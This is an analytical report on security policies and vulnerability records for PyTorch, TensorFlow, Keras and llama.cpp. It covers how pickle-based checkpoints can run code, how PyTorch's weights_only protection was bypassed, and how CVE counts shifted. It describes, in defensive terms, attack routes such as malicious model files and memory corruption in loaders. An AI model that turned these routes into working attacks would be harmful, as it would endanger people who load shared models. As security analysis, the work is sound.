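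Google employees were helping several machine learning projects with their policies in this period, and one of those employees may well have proposed the text to PyTorch. The resemblance between the TensorFlow and PyTorch policies doesn't prove this, because anyone at Meta or among PyTorch's other contributors could have copied the wording from a public file. Either way, the two competing frameworks came to describe their users' responsibilities in the same way, and Google's staff seem to have drafted much of that description.

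In Keras's text, Joyce warns operators of shared servers that malicious tenants might send graphs to run under another tenant's identity. TensorFlow's rewritten policy contains the same warning, which was probably written for TensorFlow first because it refers to graphs. If so, TensorFlow's maintainers had their new text by February 2024, three months before its earliest dated copy.

The February 2024 text for Keras has no section on untrusted models, even though Keras can store Python code in a model file. The closest warning is in the advice on shared servers, which says that people who share models "will essentially be running code provided by other users". Someone who downloads a Keras model to a laptop would have little reason to read that advice.

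Other projects have linked to PyTorch's policy instead of copying it. *Add information on security expectations with this software* (Adams, 2025) did this for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models, and took the idea from vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users. Any ambiguity in PyTorch's policy therefore also affects software that PyTorch's developers don't control.

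### How llama.cpp narrowed its scope

Llama.cpp, a volunteer project written mainly in C and C++, runs language models on ordinary computers. Its policy used the same template, with sections on untrusted models, inputs, privacy, networks and shared servers. The maintainers had earlier made one warning stricter, telling people on untrusted networks not to use the RPC feature or `llama-server`, the program that answers requests over a network.

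On 11 January 2026 the llama.cpp maintainers went further with *security* (ngxson, 2026), a policy change meant to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". Another contributor, ServeurpersoCom, approved and merged it the same day and later called it urgent. The revised policy puts the rules for reporting before the advice to users, reversing the order in the older copy.

The maintainers now define their scope by directory. It covers flaws in the main library, ggml (the code that does the arithmetic), the Python tools for GGUF model files, and the server. Within the server, they exclude the web interface, experimental features, features they don't recommend for untrusted environments, and bugs that can lead to denial of service. Researchers must supply a working demonstration, and the maintainers don't accept reports written entirely by AI. They ask for at least 90 days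 to prepare a fix, because volunteers do the work as time allows.

Listing directories has an advantage over PyTorch's approach, since a researcher can see at once whether the faulty file is on the list. But the test is crude, because the same memory error would be in or out of scope depending on where a developer had put the code.

ngxson explained some of the exclusions in a second change that day. The maintainers planned to let the web interface use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for language models to call outside tools. This would involve starting other programs on the user's machine, which is unsafe on a public server but acceptable when someone uses llama.cpp like a desktop application. ngxson wanted to prevent people from finding a problem with MCP and reporting it as a vulnerability. In his view the rules should cover only servers on public networks.

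ServeurpersoCom objected that anyone who opens the server to other machines needs a web server such as Nginx in front of it to handle logins, encryption and request limits. ngxson replied that nobody would use the feature if they had to configure that first, and suggested requiring a key whenever the server is reachable from outside the machine. They agreed that the two approaches could coexist. Georgi Gerganov, the project's founder, approved the result after ngxson merged it.

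The finished policy doesn't quite match ngxson's explanation. He wanted it to protect public servers, but the maintainers still tell users not to run `llama-server` on an untrusted network, and they exclude server features that they don't recommend for untrusted environments. Together, these passages could exclude the whole server. The maintainers can't have intended that, because they had just listed the server among the covered parts.

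A flaw from the same month shows why the server needs to be there. According to Debian's *llama.cpp* (2026), a bug report for the Linux distribution, the server accepted a negative value for a setting called `n_discard` without checking it. Once the model's context (the text it is working on) filled up, the bad value made the program write outside its memory. The sender needs no control over the model, so the argument that a hostile model can already do anything doesn't apply. The exclusion for denial of service probably doesn't apply either, because the flaw corrupts memory.

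The exclusion of untrusted models is harder to defend in llama.cpp than in PyTorch. GGUF files contain no code, so users have good reason to think of them as data. If a malformed file corrupts memory while llama.cpp reads it, the bug may be the attacker's only way in, as with TensorFlow's checkpoint flaw. The policy covers the directory containing the code that reads the file, but llama.cpp's maintainers, like PyTorch's developers, also list "untrusted models" among the topics they don't consider vulnerabilities. The policy doesn't specify which rule takes precedence.

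The narrowing also changed how researchers disclose flaws. The maintainers ask for private reports of problems within scope and public issues for everything else. In July, Corona (2026) posted a public issue, as the policy required, about a flaw in the web interface that could let an attacker run shell commands if the user had enabled certain tools and allowed them to run. Attackers could therefore read about the flaw as soon as the maintainers could.

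## The promise PyTorch makes about loading untrusted weights

In PyTorch's security policy, the developers don't count the dangers of untrusted models as vulnerabilities, but they do tell users how to load untrusted weights safely. The advice depends on `weights_only`, an option of `torch.load`, the function that reads a saved checkpoint into memory. The developers have published two advisories about failures of this option.

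### Why loading a checkpoint could run code

`torch.load` relies on pickle, so loading a file means following the instructions in it. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning pickled models, divides loading into three stages. In PyTorch they go roughly as follows:

1. `torch.load` finds the pickle data inside the file. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a checkpoint has normally been a ZIP archive since version 1.6.0. One entry, `data.pkl`, describes the structure of the saved object, and other entries hold the numbers.
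2. The pickle module works through the instructions in `data.pkl`. It builds numbers, strings and lists directly. For anything more complicated, an instruction names a function, and pickle imports that function and calls it with arguments from the file.
3. The results of these calls become the loaded model, or a table of weights that the program then copies into a model.

Pickle rebuilds a tensor by calling functions, so even a legitimate checkpoint contains function calls. But the standard pickle module will import and call any function that a file names, including ones unrelated to tensors, so a malicious file can run commands with the user's permissions. Inspecting the weights afterwards doesn't help, because the commands have already run by the time `torch.load` returns.

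According to slides from Black Hat (2024), two GitHub issues about pickle in PyTorch date from February 2021, and `weights_only` was added in October 2022. With the option on, `torch.load` uses its own interpreter instead of Python's pickle module. When a file names a function or class, this interpreter looks for the name on an approved list instead of importing it, and stops with an error if the name isn't there. The list in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)* was short and covered Python's basic values and containers, plus tensors, parameters and the storage objects that hold their numbers.

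Loading a file can therefore still call functions, but only those that PyTorch's developers have chosen. The protection fails if a file reaches the program by some other route or if the restricted interpreter has a bug, and both have since happened.

### Changing the default

At first the option was off by default, although an environment variable could force it on everywhere. In November 2024, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that `weights_only=True` would become the default in version 2.6, which came out in January 2025. The main reason was that pickle can import and run arbitrary functions. The developer cited a recent case in which an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance attacked training on a large cluster, partly by inserting code into model checkpoints.

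That example is a good argument for changing the default rather than just advising people to turn the option on. The files came from inside the company, so colleagues who loaded them would hardly have thought of them as untrusted. The developer claimed only that the change should "incrementally improve" the safety of `torch.load`.

Users had some notice of the change, because from version 2.4 `torch.load` printed a warning when a program relied on the old default. The warning text in PyTorch's *Add warning for weights_only (#129239)* explains that malicious pickle data can execute code and links to the security policy's passage on untrusted models. Programmers who had never opened the policy may well have learned of it from this warning.

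Plain tables of weights went on loading as before, but several other kinds of file did not:

- Files that contain a whole model object now fail. PyTorch's developers had long recommended saving only the weights, and they tell people with old files of this kind to set `weights_only=False`.
- Files that contain NumPy arrays or customised tensor types may need extra entries on the approved list, which users have to add themselves.

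The error message lists both remedies and warns users to apply them only if they trust the source. Switching the option off is much easier than extending the list, which can take several attempts. PyTorch's tool for finding unapproved names examines the file without running it, so it misses types that appear only during loading, such as certain NumPy number types.

Users who add names to PyTorch's list also become responsible for judging them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticizes Skops, another library that asks users to approve objects by hand, because its security depends partly on how well they review those objects. The same criticism applies to PyTorch's list, at least once users extend it.

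Some maintainers restored the old behaviour. *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*, a change to a software packaging project, rewrites one line of the torchsnapshot library so that it calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`. *PickleBall* (2025) suggests this is common. In a sample of repositories with pickled models, 15.4% contained a model that the restricted loader could not load, and those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. The Flair library's models need functions that aren't on the approved list, so its code turns the restriction off for everyone who loads them. An administrator can override such code with the environment variable, but the models then won't load.

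### What the policy promises

In the policy released with version 2.6.0, PyTorch's developers call `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` "secure to our knowledge", but concede that it has a "significantly larger surface of attack" than safetensors. They add that loading an untrusted checkpoint with the option off "MUST never be done". This wording is firmer than most of the policy's advice, which largely recommends preferring one option over another and being careful.

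Oddly, both statements appear under the heading for topics that the developers say are not vulnerabilities. The developers have still treated both of the option's failures as vulnerabilities. They published them as security advisories in PyTorch's GitHub repository, and GitHub assigned the CVE numbers.

### The first failure: CVE-2025-32434

GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reproduces Ji'an Zhou's report that a malicious file could run code even when loaded with `weights_only=True`. Zhou argues that people choose this setting to protect themselves because PyTorch's security page treats it as safe and everyone knows that `weights_only=False` is not. The flaw affected every version up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates it 9.3 out of 10 (Critical).

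The advisory doesn't explain the cause, but Alexander Lent did in a December 2025 comment on Red Hat's bug tracker. Older versions of PyTorch saved files in a format based on tar archives, which PyTorch has no safe way to load. When `torch.load` received one of these files, it loaded it unsafely, regardless of how the option was set. The fix adds a check. Fedora, a Linux distribution, adapted the fix for PyTorch 2.5.1, and its version includes a test that such files now produce an error.

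TorchScript, a format that stores a model's calculation along with its weights so that the model can run without Python, provided a second route around the restriction. According to *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, the abstract of a 2025 DEF CON talk, PyTorch's documentation described `weights_only=True` as safe. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, an automated summary of a related talk by researchers at Alibaba Cloud, reports that TorchScript files went through separate code with more than 2,000 built-in operators. A hostile file could use some of these to read and write files. HiddenLayer's researchers found a similar problem in TensorFlow's saved graphs, where attackers can misuse legitimate ops. PyTorch's developers wrote a separate change to stop `torch.load` from taking the TorchScript route when `weights_only=True` is set. It isn't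 clear whether the CVE was meant to cover both routes or just one.

The advisory appeared on 18 April 2025, nearly three months after the fixed release, so anyone who had upgraded quickly was already protected. But most of the people it affected had followed PyTorch's security policy. A user on version 2.5.1 who loaded a stranger's checkpoint with `weights_only=True`, for example, was doing exactly what the policy advised.

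Other projects had also relied on the option. vLLM, which serves language models, had fixed a flaw by adding `weights_only=True` to its `torch.load` calls. Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* records that the fix did not work on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, so vLLM's maintainers had to publish a second advisory about the same danger.

People who couldn't upgrade had a harder time. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user described copying ten changes into the old version and getting a series of test failures. The reply was that a backport made little sense for such an old release, and that the CVE "only matters if you load untrusted model from the wild", which people generally shouldn't do. This advice is reasonable but stricter than the policy, which allows people to load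 untrusted weights if they use the option that had just failed.

### The second failure: memory corruption in the restricted loader

On 27 January 2026 PyTorch's developers published another advisory, again crediting Ji'an Zhou. This time the fault was inside the restricted interpreter. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) gives two causes, both of them missing checks:

- Pickle has instructions that add entries to a dictionary, and the interpreter accepted them for objects that weren't dictionaries.
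- A checkpoint states how many numbers each storage object contains, and the loader did not compare this with the amount of data actually in the file.

Either mistake could corrupt memory when a user loaded a malicious checkpoint, which might let an attacker run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both. The flaw, also known as CVE-2026-24747, has a severity score of 8.8 (High).

Like TensorFlow's checkpoint flaw, the bug gives the attacker a new capability, because someone who supplies only the weights should not be able to run code when the option is on.

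News of the flaw may have reached the public well before the advisory. The CVE record links to an ordinary GitHub issue, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5024* (2025) dates the flaw to 17 September 2025, four months earlier. If that is when the issue appeared, attackers could have read about it all that time. (Positive Technologies, a security company, also calls the flaw "fully weaponized", while the assessment by the US agency CISA from 30 January 2026 lists no known exploitation.)

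Linux distributors disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Red Hat rated it "Important" and issued a fix for one of its AI products. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* labels it a "minor issue" and lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, packaged in two Debian releases, as still vulnerable. Debian gives no reason, but its maintainers may assume that few people load strangers' checkpoints with the packaged version. The older package came with the seven-line security file, which contains no promise about checkpoints. The newer package's source includes the statement that `weights_only=True` is secure, which is no longer true of that version.

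The advisory also has a clerical problem that could have left people without a warning. OSV's copy of it names the Python package `pytorch`, but people install the package as `torch`. The 2025 advisory listed both names. A tool that matches package names against the GitHub advisory alone could miss the flaw, but one that also reads OSV's separate entry for `torch`, *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), should find it.

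Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* describes a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026 in which researchers used TorchScript files to trigger a memory error despite `weights_only=True`. This may be the older TorchScript route or a new one.

### A loader that the promise does not mention

PyTorch also loads files through `torch.export.load`, which reads `.pt2` files containing a model's calculation exported from Python code. In March 2026, ez-lbz (2026), a user of the vulnerability database VulDB, reported in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* that this function gave callers no way to require safe loading. It could fall back to unrestricted pickle without telling the user if a setting inside the file specified pickle or if an error occurred during the safe attempt.

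The first situation is the more troubling, because whoever wrote the file decides whether the protection applies to it.

ez-lbz sent the report to VulDB on 7 March, having proposed a fix as a public pull request to PyTorch. VulDB, which can assign CVE numbers itself, accepted the report two weeks later and published it as CVE-2026-4538. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) notes that the project had heard about the problem through the pull request "but has not reacted yet". OSV's copy, last modified in July 2026, still has that sentence, though nobody may have checked it since March.

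PyTorch's developers could defend leaving this issue alone. Their promise covers only `torch.load`, and a `.pt2` file holds a model, so loading a stranger's file looks like running an untrusted model. But someone who knows that PyTorch made safe loading the default in version 2.6 could reasonably expect it to apply to the newer function too. Under the CVE Program's rules on default settings, it matters whether the effects would surprise people, and a silent switch to pickle probably would.

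In each of the three cases a victim loads a malicious file and the attacker's code may run, yet the severity scores are far apart:

| Record | Attacker's position | User action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | Over a network | None | 9.3 (CVSS version 4) |
| CVE-2026-24747 | Over a network | Required | 8.8 (version 3.1) |
| CVE-2026-4538 | On the victim's machine, with an account | None | 5.3 (version 3.1) or 4.8 (version 4) |

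Somebody has to load the file in all three, so the second row describes the attack most accurately. VulDB also rated the harm to the victim as low, which seems inconsistent with a report of arbitrary code execution. OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) lists an even lower score of 1.9, probably because that score is reduced when a flaw has demonstration code but no known attacks.

### How a guarantee creates a vulnerability

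PyTorch's developers treat it as documented behaviour that a malicious checkpoint can run any code when loaded with `weights_only=False`. The same result with `weights_only=True` was a critical vulnerability only because they had told users that setting was safe. A promise like that gives researchers a specific claim to disprove. Zhou only had to show that the option didn't do what the security page described, without finding a production model that used a faulty op or explaining how an outsider might reach it, as TensorFlow's maintainers would now ask.

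Hugging Face had a similar problem with Diffusers, its library for models that generate images and video. A model repository may include Python code, and the `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether that code may run. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three ways in which code ran without the user's permission. The library checked for custom code during the first of two requests to the model site, so it missed code that appeared only later. All three flaws received CVE numbers, with scores from 7.5 to 8.8, and the maintainers fixed them in version 0.38.0. Without such a setting, running the repository's code would be expected behavior.

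When a framework clearly documents a danger, the blame can pass to programs that ignore the warning. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31214* describes a vulnerability in a script in the ml-engineering project that opens checkpoints with `torch.load` "without enabling" `weights_only=True`. The record doesn't mention the PyTorch version, which matters because the option has been on by default since version 2.6. Unless the script explicitly turns it off, the flaw should exist only for people using an older version.

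The promise mostly affects what the maintainers do. Others can still create vulnerability records, as VulDB did for `torch.export.load`. GitHub did withdraw the RPC advisory, but PyTorch had made no promise about RPC.

This can mislead anyone who judges software by its advisories. TensorFlow's maintainers discourage loading any untrusted checkpoint, so a vulnerability in checkpoint loading breaks no promise and may never get an advisory. PyTorch's developers offered a way to load untrusted weights and received two serious advisories when it failed. PyTorch users are still better off, since they have a safer way to load files and are told when it fails.

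### Safetensors

Safetensors, the format that PyTorch's developers recommend most strongly, avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file begins with a list of each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is the numbers themselves. *DITTO* groups it with GGUF and protocol buffers as formats that restrict a file to a fixed kind of data. The loader needs no list of approved functions because the file can't specify a function call. It still has to check that the declared sizes match the data, which is one of the checks missing from PyTorch's restricted loader, but it has much less to get wrong.

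A safetensors file can't hold arbitrary Python objects, so people who want to share a complete model have to provide its code separately. The restricted loader has much the same limitation in practice, because users have to create the model before they can load the weights into it.

A safe weight format doesn't protect the user from the software around it, either. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* covers flaws that the security company Palo Alto Networks found in three libraries from Nvidia, Salesforce and Apple. The libraries passed a model's metadata, the descriptive settings that accompany the weights, to a shared component that could execute it as code. Nvidia rated its flaw 7.8 for severity, and Salesforce rated its own 9.8. All three companies had fixed their libraries by the end of July 2025, and Palo Alto knew of no attacks as of that December.

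Hugging Face developed the safetensors format, which moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face called the move a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default". That would require a change to PyTorch, because in the version 2.6 documentation, `torch.save` uses pickle unless the programmer chooses otherwise.

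## Vulnerability records for both frameworks since the policies changed

TensorFlow's advisories stopped in early 2023. PyTorch had no CVE records that year, but in 2025 it got about two a month, nearly all from outside the project.

### The yearly counts

The advisories in the table come from an October 2025 copy of TensorFlow's own index. TensorFlow's CVE records come from stack.watch's *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow*, which runs to April 2026. The table also gives both of stack.watch's listings for PyTorch, *Pytorch Pytorch* (to May 2026) and *Pytorch Linux Foundation Pytorch* (to March 2026). The last row counts the flaws that Debian tracks for its PyTorch package, up to late 2026, grouped by the year in the CVE number.

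| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow advisories | 20 | 0 | 0 | no figure |
| TensorFlow CVE records | 22 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| PyTorch CVE records, first label | 0 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| PyTorch CVE records, second label | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| PyTorch CVE records, by CVE number | 0 | 3 | 25 | 11 |

One of the 22 TensorFlow records for 2023 is the flaw in the Java library that loads TensorFlow models. The other 21 all date from March 2023 and nearly match the 20 advisories. The index has no entry for the `Convolution3DTranspose` crash. It lists a `TensorListSplit` flaw twice, with the same title and finder, but has nothing under `LookupTableImportV2`, which has a CVE. One of the two duplicates is probably a mislabelled `LookupTableImportV2` entry.

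TensorFlow seems to have published no advisory after TFSA-2023-020, the last entry in its index. In August 2026, GitLab's list for the `tensorflow` package had no heading for 2025 or 2026, and the newest TensorFlow flaw Debian listed in January 2026 had a 2023 number.

PyTorch's totals depend on the database. The tracker's two labels add up to 25 for 2025, the same as Debian's figure, but for 2024 they add up to more than twice Debian's, so some records probably appear under both labels. Debian's table contains only flaws that remain open in at least one of its releases, so it might miss some. But in July 2026, Radical Notion's *Linux Foundation pytorch Vulnerabilities* listed 31 PyTorch records since 2022. Debian's entries up to then also total 31, with one older record from 2022 added and a flaw in a separate PyTorch server left out.

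### TensorFlow's three later records

None of TensorFlow's three CVE records since 2023 has an entry in the project's index. The tracker doesn't list who assigned them, but their wording and numbering give some clues.

CVE-2023-33976 concerns `array_ops.upper_bound`, which finds where a value belongs in a sorted list. The function crashes with a segmentation fault unless it receives a rank-2 tensor, meaning a table with rows and columns. The description lists version 2.13 as a future release that will include the fix, so someone wrote it before that version came out in mid-2023, but the record appeared only on 30 July 2024. The wording matches the maintainers' 2022 descriptions, so they probably wrote it and got the CVE number through GitHub. The record looks like a leftover from the old policy. Under the new one, the flaw would usually be out of scope because a model's author normally fixes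 the rank of a tensor. The index also has a 2022 entry for a segmentation fault in `LowerBound` and `UpperBound`, so the first fix may have been incomplete.

CVE-2025-0649 covers a TensorFlow Serving crash on JSON input. Google is the most likely assigner, because it assigns CVEs for its own products and the description refers to "Google's Tensorflow serving". If so, Google accepted a flaw that a strict reading of TensorFlow's policy excludes. The decision was still sensible, because a stranger could crash a server running a sound model.

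CVE-2025-55556, the oddest of the three, concerns TensorFlow 2.18.0, which gave random results when it compiled Embedding, a layer that turns items such as words into rows of numbers. Its number falls among seven PyTorch records, numbered from CVE-2025-55551 to CVE-2025-55560, several of which also concern compiled models. One person or team probably tested both frameworks and filed the results together. MITRE, which often uses the phrase "was discovered to" in its records, may have assigned these.

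The description mentions no attacker and no harm beyond "unexpected behavior", so TensorFlow's maintainers would have had good reason to reject the report under either version of their policy. They would have had less reason to reject it if the random numbers were leftover memory contents, as in the 2021 `tf.map_fn` flaw, but nothing in the description suggests this. The tracker classifies the flaw as "Embedded Malicious Code", perhaps because of the layer's name.

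### PyTorch crashes that outsiders recorded

Of PyTorch's 25 records for 2025, one is CVE-2025-32434, the failure of `weights_only=True`, which the developers published themselves. Another eleven are mostly crashes and memory errors in individual functions, and the other thirteen are a mixture of compiler faults, wrong answers and ordinary errors.

The descriptions of the eleven follow a formula. In GitLab's copies, a function has a vulnerability "classified as critical" or "problematic", its "manipulation" leads to memory corruption or denial of service, and someone has disclosed an exploit. The functions include `torch.lstm_cell`, `torch.jit.script` and `ctc_loss`. The record for CVE-2026-4538, the flaw in loading `.pt2` files, uses almost the same formula, and Lutra Security's copy lists VulDB as the assigner, so VulDB probably assigned the eleven as well.

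Most of these flaws require local access, which weakens the case for calling them vulnerabilities. Someone who can call `torch.lstm_cell` with bad arguments on a machine is normally running Python code there already, and can delete files or steal data without the bug. The formula's "critical" label is also a poor guide to severity. The memory error in `pad_packed_sequence` has that label, but CVEFeed scores it 5.3 out of 10. The highest-scoring of the early flaws, at 7.5, involves an internal function of the profiler, PyTorch's tool for measuring speed. According to the description, an attacker could exploit it remotely, though it is hard to see how a stranger would reach that function.

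These reports got CVE numbers partly because VulDB accepts reports from its users and can assign numbers without the developers' agreement. PyTorch's developers get their CVE numbers through GitHub and don't appear to be a numbering authority themselves, so an outside body has no obvious supplier's authority to defer to. Under the CVE Program's current rules, an authority that can't reach a clear decision should also assign the number, and PyTorch's policy is little help in deciding because it has no rule on crashes in ops. The record for `mkldnn_max_pool2d` links to the policy, presumably as a reason for doubt.

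The thirteen other records include faults with no evident attacker. Debian's summaries describe a bitwise operation that gives incorrect output, a "Name Error" (Python's error for an undefined name) and a syntax error in a PyTorch file. CVE-2025-63396 concerns what happens when a programmer forgets to call `profiler.stop()`. The summary of CVE-2025-46153 lists the affected versions as "before 3.7.0", a version that doesn't exist. This is probably a mistake for 2.7.0, but a scanner that used 3.7.0 would flag every release of PyTorch.

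The 2026 records are more worrying. Besides the second `weights_only` failure and VulDB's `.pt2` record, Debian lists a flaw in TorchServe, a separate program for serving PyTorch models, and eight consecutively numbered records from late in the year. All eight concern code that loads, saves or converts files. They include command injection and directory traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder) in the loader for compiled model packages, and unsafe unpacking of saved objects in several other functions. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports, may have assigned the eight records, since their titles follow its format. Debian had no fix for any of them, even in its development version.

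PyTorch's developers could classify most of these under "untrusted models". That argument is weaker for `load_state_dict_from_url`, which downloads a table of weights, because a user might well assume that it offers the same protection as `torch.load` with `weights_only=True`.

### An advisory withdrawn as "known functionality"

The developers' documentation had more effect on an advisory about RPC, the remote-procedure-call component of `torch.distributed`. The advisory's original text, which GitLab also reproduces, covers PyTorch versions up to 2.3.1. RPC sends work as PythonUDF objects (UDF usually stands for "user-defined function"), and the receiving machine unpacks them without a security check, so an attacker could run code on that machine by sending a malicious object.

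The advisory accurately describes what RPC does, and PyTorch's policy includes nearly the same description as a warning. GitHub withdrew the advisory because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

Withdrawing the alert was reasonable, since an operator who has exposed the port needs to close it, and upgrading would not help. But an operator who never read the policy might have learned about the danger from the alert.

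GitHub keeps a withdrawn notice online so that old links still work, and databases that copied it may handle the withdrawal differently. The CVE for the similar flaw in the Black Duck thread was rejected, but the scanner kept reporting it. The record for a third flaw, CVE-2024-48063, is still live. Tenable marks it as disputed, while CVEFeed lists it as Critical, with a score of 9.8.

### Why TensorFlow's count fell

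The narrower definition of a vulnerability is the obvious explanation for the fall in TensorFlow's records. Other possible explanations are that researchers sent fewer reports, earlier fuzzing had already found most of the bugs it could, TensorFlow lost users, or Google assigned fewer people to the work.

The batch sizes are evidence against the bugs having run out. The index groups entries by affected versions, and in release order the batches had 108, 58 and 34 entries in 2021, about 59, 24, 60 and 27 in 2022, and 20 in 2023, with none after that. If the bugs had been running out, the numbers would probably have dwindled over several more releases. Researchers also kept finding faults in ops that the maintainers had already repaired, such as `EditDistance`.

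A fall in the number of reports could explain more of the drop in advisories. Brown University and Singapore Management University, which together supplied about a third of the 2022 advisories, have none in 2023. Fifteen of the 20 entries for 2023 credit a single team at Qihoo 360, so most of the reports would have stopped if that team had moved to other software. Some reports still arrived, including one of a crash in `tf.nn.max_pool3d` that huntr marked "informative" in April 2024. Researchers may also have stopped reporting crashes because crashes no longer earned a CVE or a bounty, in which case the new rules partly caused the fall in reports.

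The index also suggests a change inside Google. It lists TensorFlow's own developers as the source of 39 of the 2022 advisories, but labels none of the 2023 flaws "discovered internally". Either fewer developers were looking for flaws, or they had begun to fix what they found without writing an advisory. The change came by early 2023, probably before the maintainers rewrote the policy, so the new text may have recorded a shift already under way.

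TensorFlow's advisories stopped between one release and the next. A loss of users to PyTorch would also make TensorFlow less interesting to researchers, but people abandon a framework over years, so this probably doesn't explain such a sudden stop.

The rule change fits the numbers best. Of the 21 TensorFlow flaws from March 2023, only about three plausibly involve data that an outsider might send to an ordinary model:

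- `Convolution3DTranspose` fails a CHECK when an input has a dimension of size zero. According to GitLab, the finders built a single-layer model that works well with normal inputs and crashes on this one.
- The floating point exception in `AudioSpectrogram` could affect a model that handles visitors' sound files.
- CVE-2023-25667, probably the GIF flaw in the index, is an integer overflow that occurs when the number of frames times the height, width and number of colour channels reaches 2^31. A Full HD screen recording of 346 frames is enough, since 346 × 1080 × 1920 × 3 is about 2.152 billion and 2^31 is about 2.147 billion.

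Only the last looks like a possible memory error, so the new policy would have reduced the 21 records to between one and three. Over the next three years TensorFlow had one, two and zero records respectively, which is roughly consistent with the effect of the policy alone.

The rule doesn't explain why outsiders recorded so few TensorFlow crashes, since VulDB wasn't bound by PyTorch's policy and wouldn't have been bound by TensorFlow's. The reason may be that under the CVE Program's rules the supplier's own numbering authority decides first, and for TensorFlow that is plausibly Google. An outside body can still act after Google has declined, as the CERT Coordination Center did for Keras, but few people would pursue that for a crash in a pooling op. Fewer people may also have been testing TensorFlow by 2025. Annual counts of the reports Google received and rejected would settle most of this,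 but Google doesn't publish them.

On current evidence, the decline within 2021 and 2022 was probably due in good part to changes in who was reporting, and the complete stop in 2023 to the maintainers' decision about what to publish.

### Fixes without advisories

The main objection to the narrower scope is that it hides real memory errors. If the maintainers rule one out of scope, they publish no advisory, so scanners raise no alert and companies on older versions don't know to upgrade. Distributors who maintain an old version also have no advisory to identify which of several thousand code changes they should copy into it. If the maintainers have misjudged who can reach the flaw, nobody outside the project is likely to notice.

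The usual reply is that an ordinary bug still gets fixed. PyTorch provides a partial test, because outsiders recorded flaws in 2025 that its developers hadn't published as vulnerabilities. Debian lists 15 of those 24 as fixed in its development version. The fixes are unevenly spread:

| PyTorch records from 2025, apart from CVE-2025-32434 | Fixed in Debian's development version | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|
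| Crashes and memory errors in the formulaic records | 4 | 7 |
| Compiler faults, wrong answers and other errors | 11 | 2 |

A plausible reason for the difference is that wrong answers affect people who are using PyTorch normally, and those people complain. A crash that needs absurd arguments troubles almost nobody except a fuzzer. Developers who rank bugs by the number of users they affect will fix the first kind sooner, but this ranking could leave a memory error open for a long time if only an attacker would ever trigger it. The memory corruption in `torch.jit.script` was still open in Debian's list in late 2026, more than a year after someone had published an exploit. (Debian may also list a flaw as open because nobody has checked whether a newer version fixes it, so 15 is a minimum.)

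The reply also assumes that people upgrade. Debian's stable release, trixie, contains PyTorch 2.6.0, and all 24 flaws remain open there. Debian marks them "no DSA", meaning that it doesn't plan to issue a security advisory for them. The CVE records made the flaws visible but did not get the fixes to trixie users.

The same test is impossible for TensorFlow because it has hardly any records. The one useful case is `upper_bound`. The maintainers planned to put the fix into version 2.13 and copy it into 2.12, and the CVE appeared about a year after version 2.13. If they kept to the plan, people on older versions spent that year without public notice that they were missing a fix. The two 2025 records are also absent from GitLab's list for the `tensorflow` package, so a scanner relying on that list would have missed both. The absence of the TensorFlow Serving record is understandable, because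 Serving is a different program.

More records would not necessarily keep users better informed. Radical Notion counted 31 PyTorch flaws, none of which was in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Seventeen had a public exploit, but for many of these bugs that may be only a short program that crashes. Scores for a single flaw can also differ widely. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026), an entry from the Python packaging community's advisory database, rates the `.pt2` loading flaw 7.8, while CVELogic, another vulnerability database, lists it at 1.9. A company that blocks any package with a flaw rated 7.0 or higher would reject PyTorch 2.10.0 based on the first score and install it based on the second.

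## Whether users can carry the responsibility the policies give them

When maintainers publish fewer advisories, users depend more on the advice in the security policies. To follow it, they have to know that a model is code, decide whether they trust its supplier, and run the model in a sandbox if they don't. Researchers have studied what users know and which models they download, but there is much less evidence about sandboxing.

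### What users believe about loading a model

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* includes a survey of people who work with machine learning. Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano recruited them through social media and by contacting them directly, without telling them the survey was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of those, 33 gave machine learning or AI as their main field and nine gave cybersecurity.

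Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be with four short Python scripts that load a shared model. Two scripts used PyTorch, one with `weights_only` off and one with it on. The other two used Keras, one with `safe_mode` off and one with it on. `safe_mode` is meant to block code stored in a model file. Respondents could also give reasons for any discomfort.

| Script | Average comfort | Respondents worried about arbitrary code |
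|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |

With either option off, a hostile file can run arbitrary code. Yet 25 of the 53 respondents did not mention this danger for the PyTorch script, even though all had experience with shared models and several were security specialists. The option names may explain part of the gap between the frameworks, since `safe_mode=False` sounds dangerous, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about how much of the file to load.

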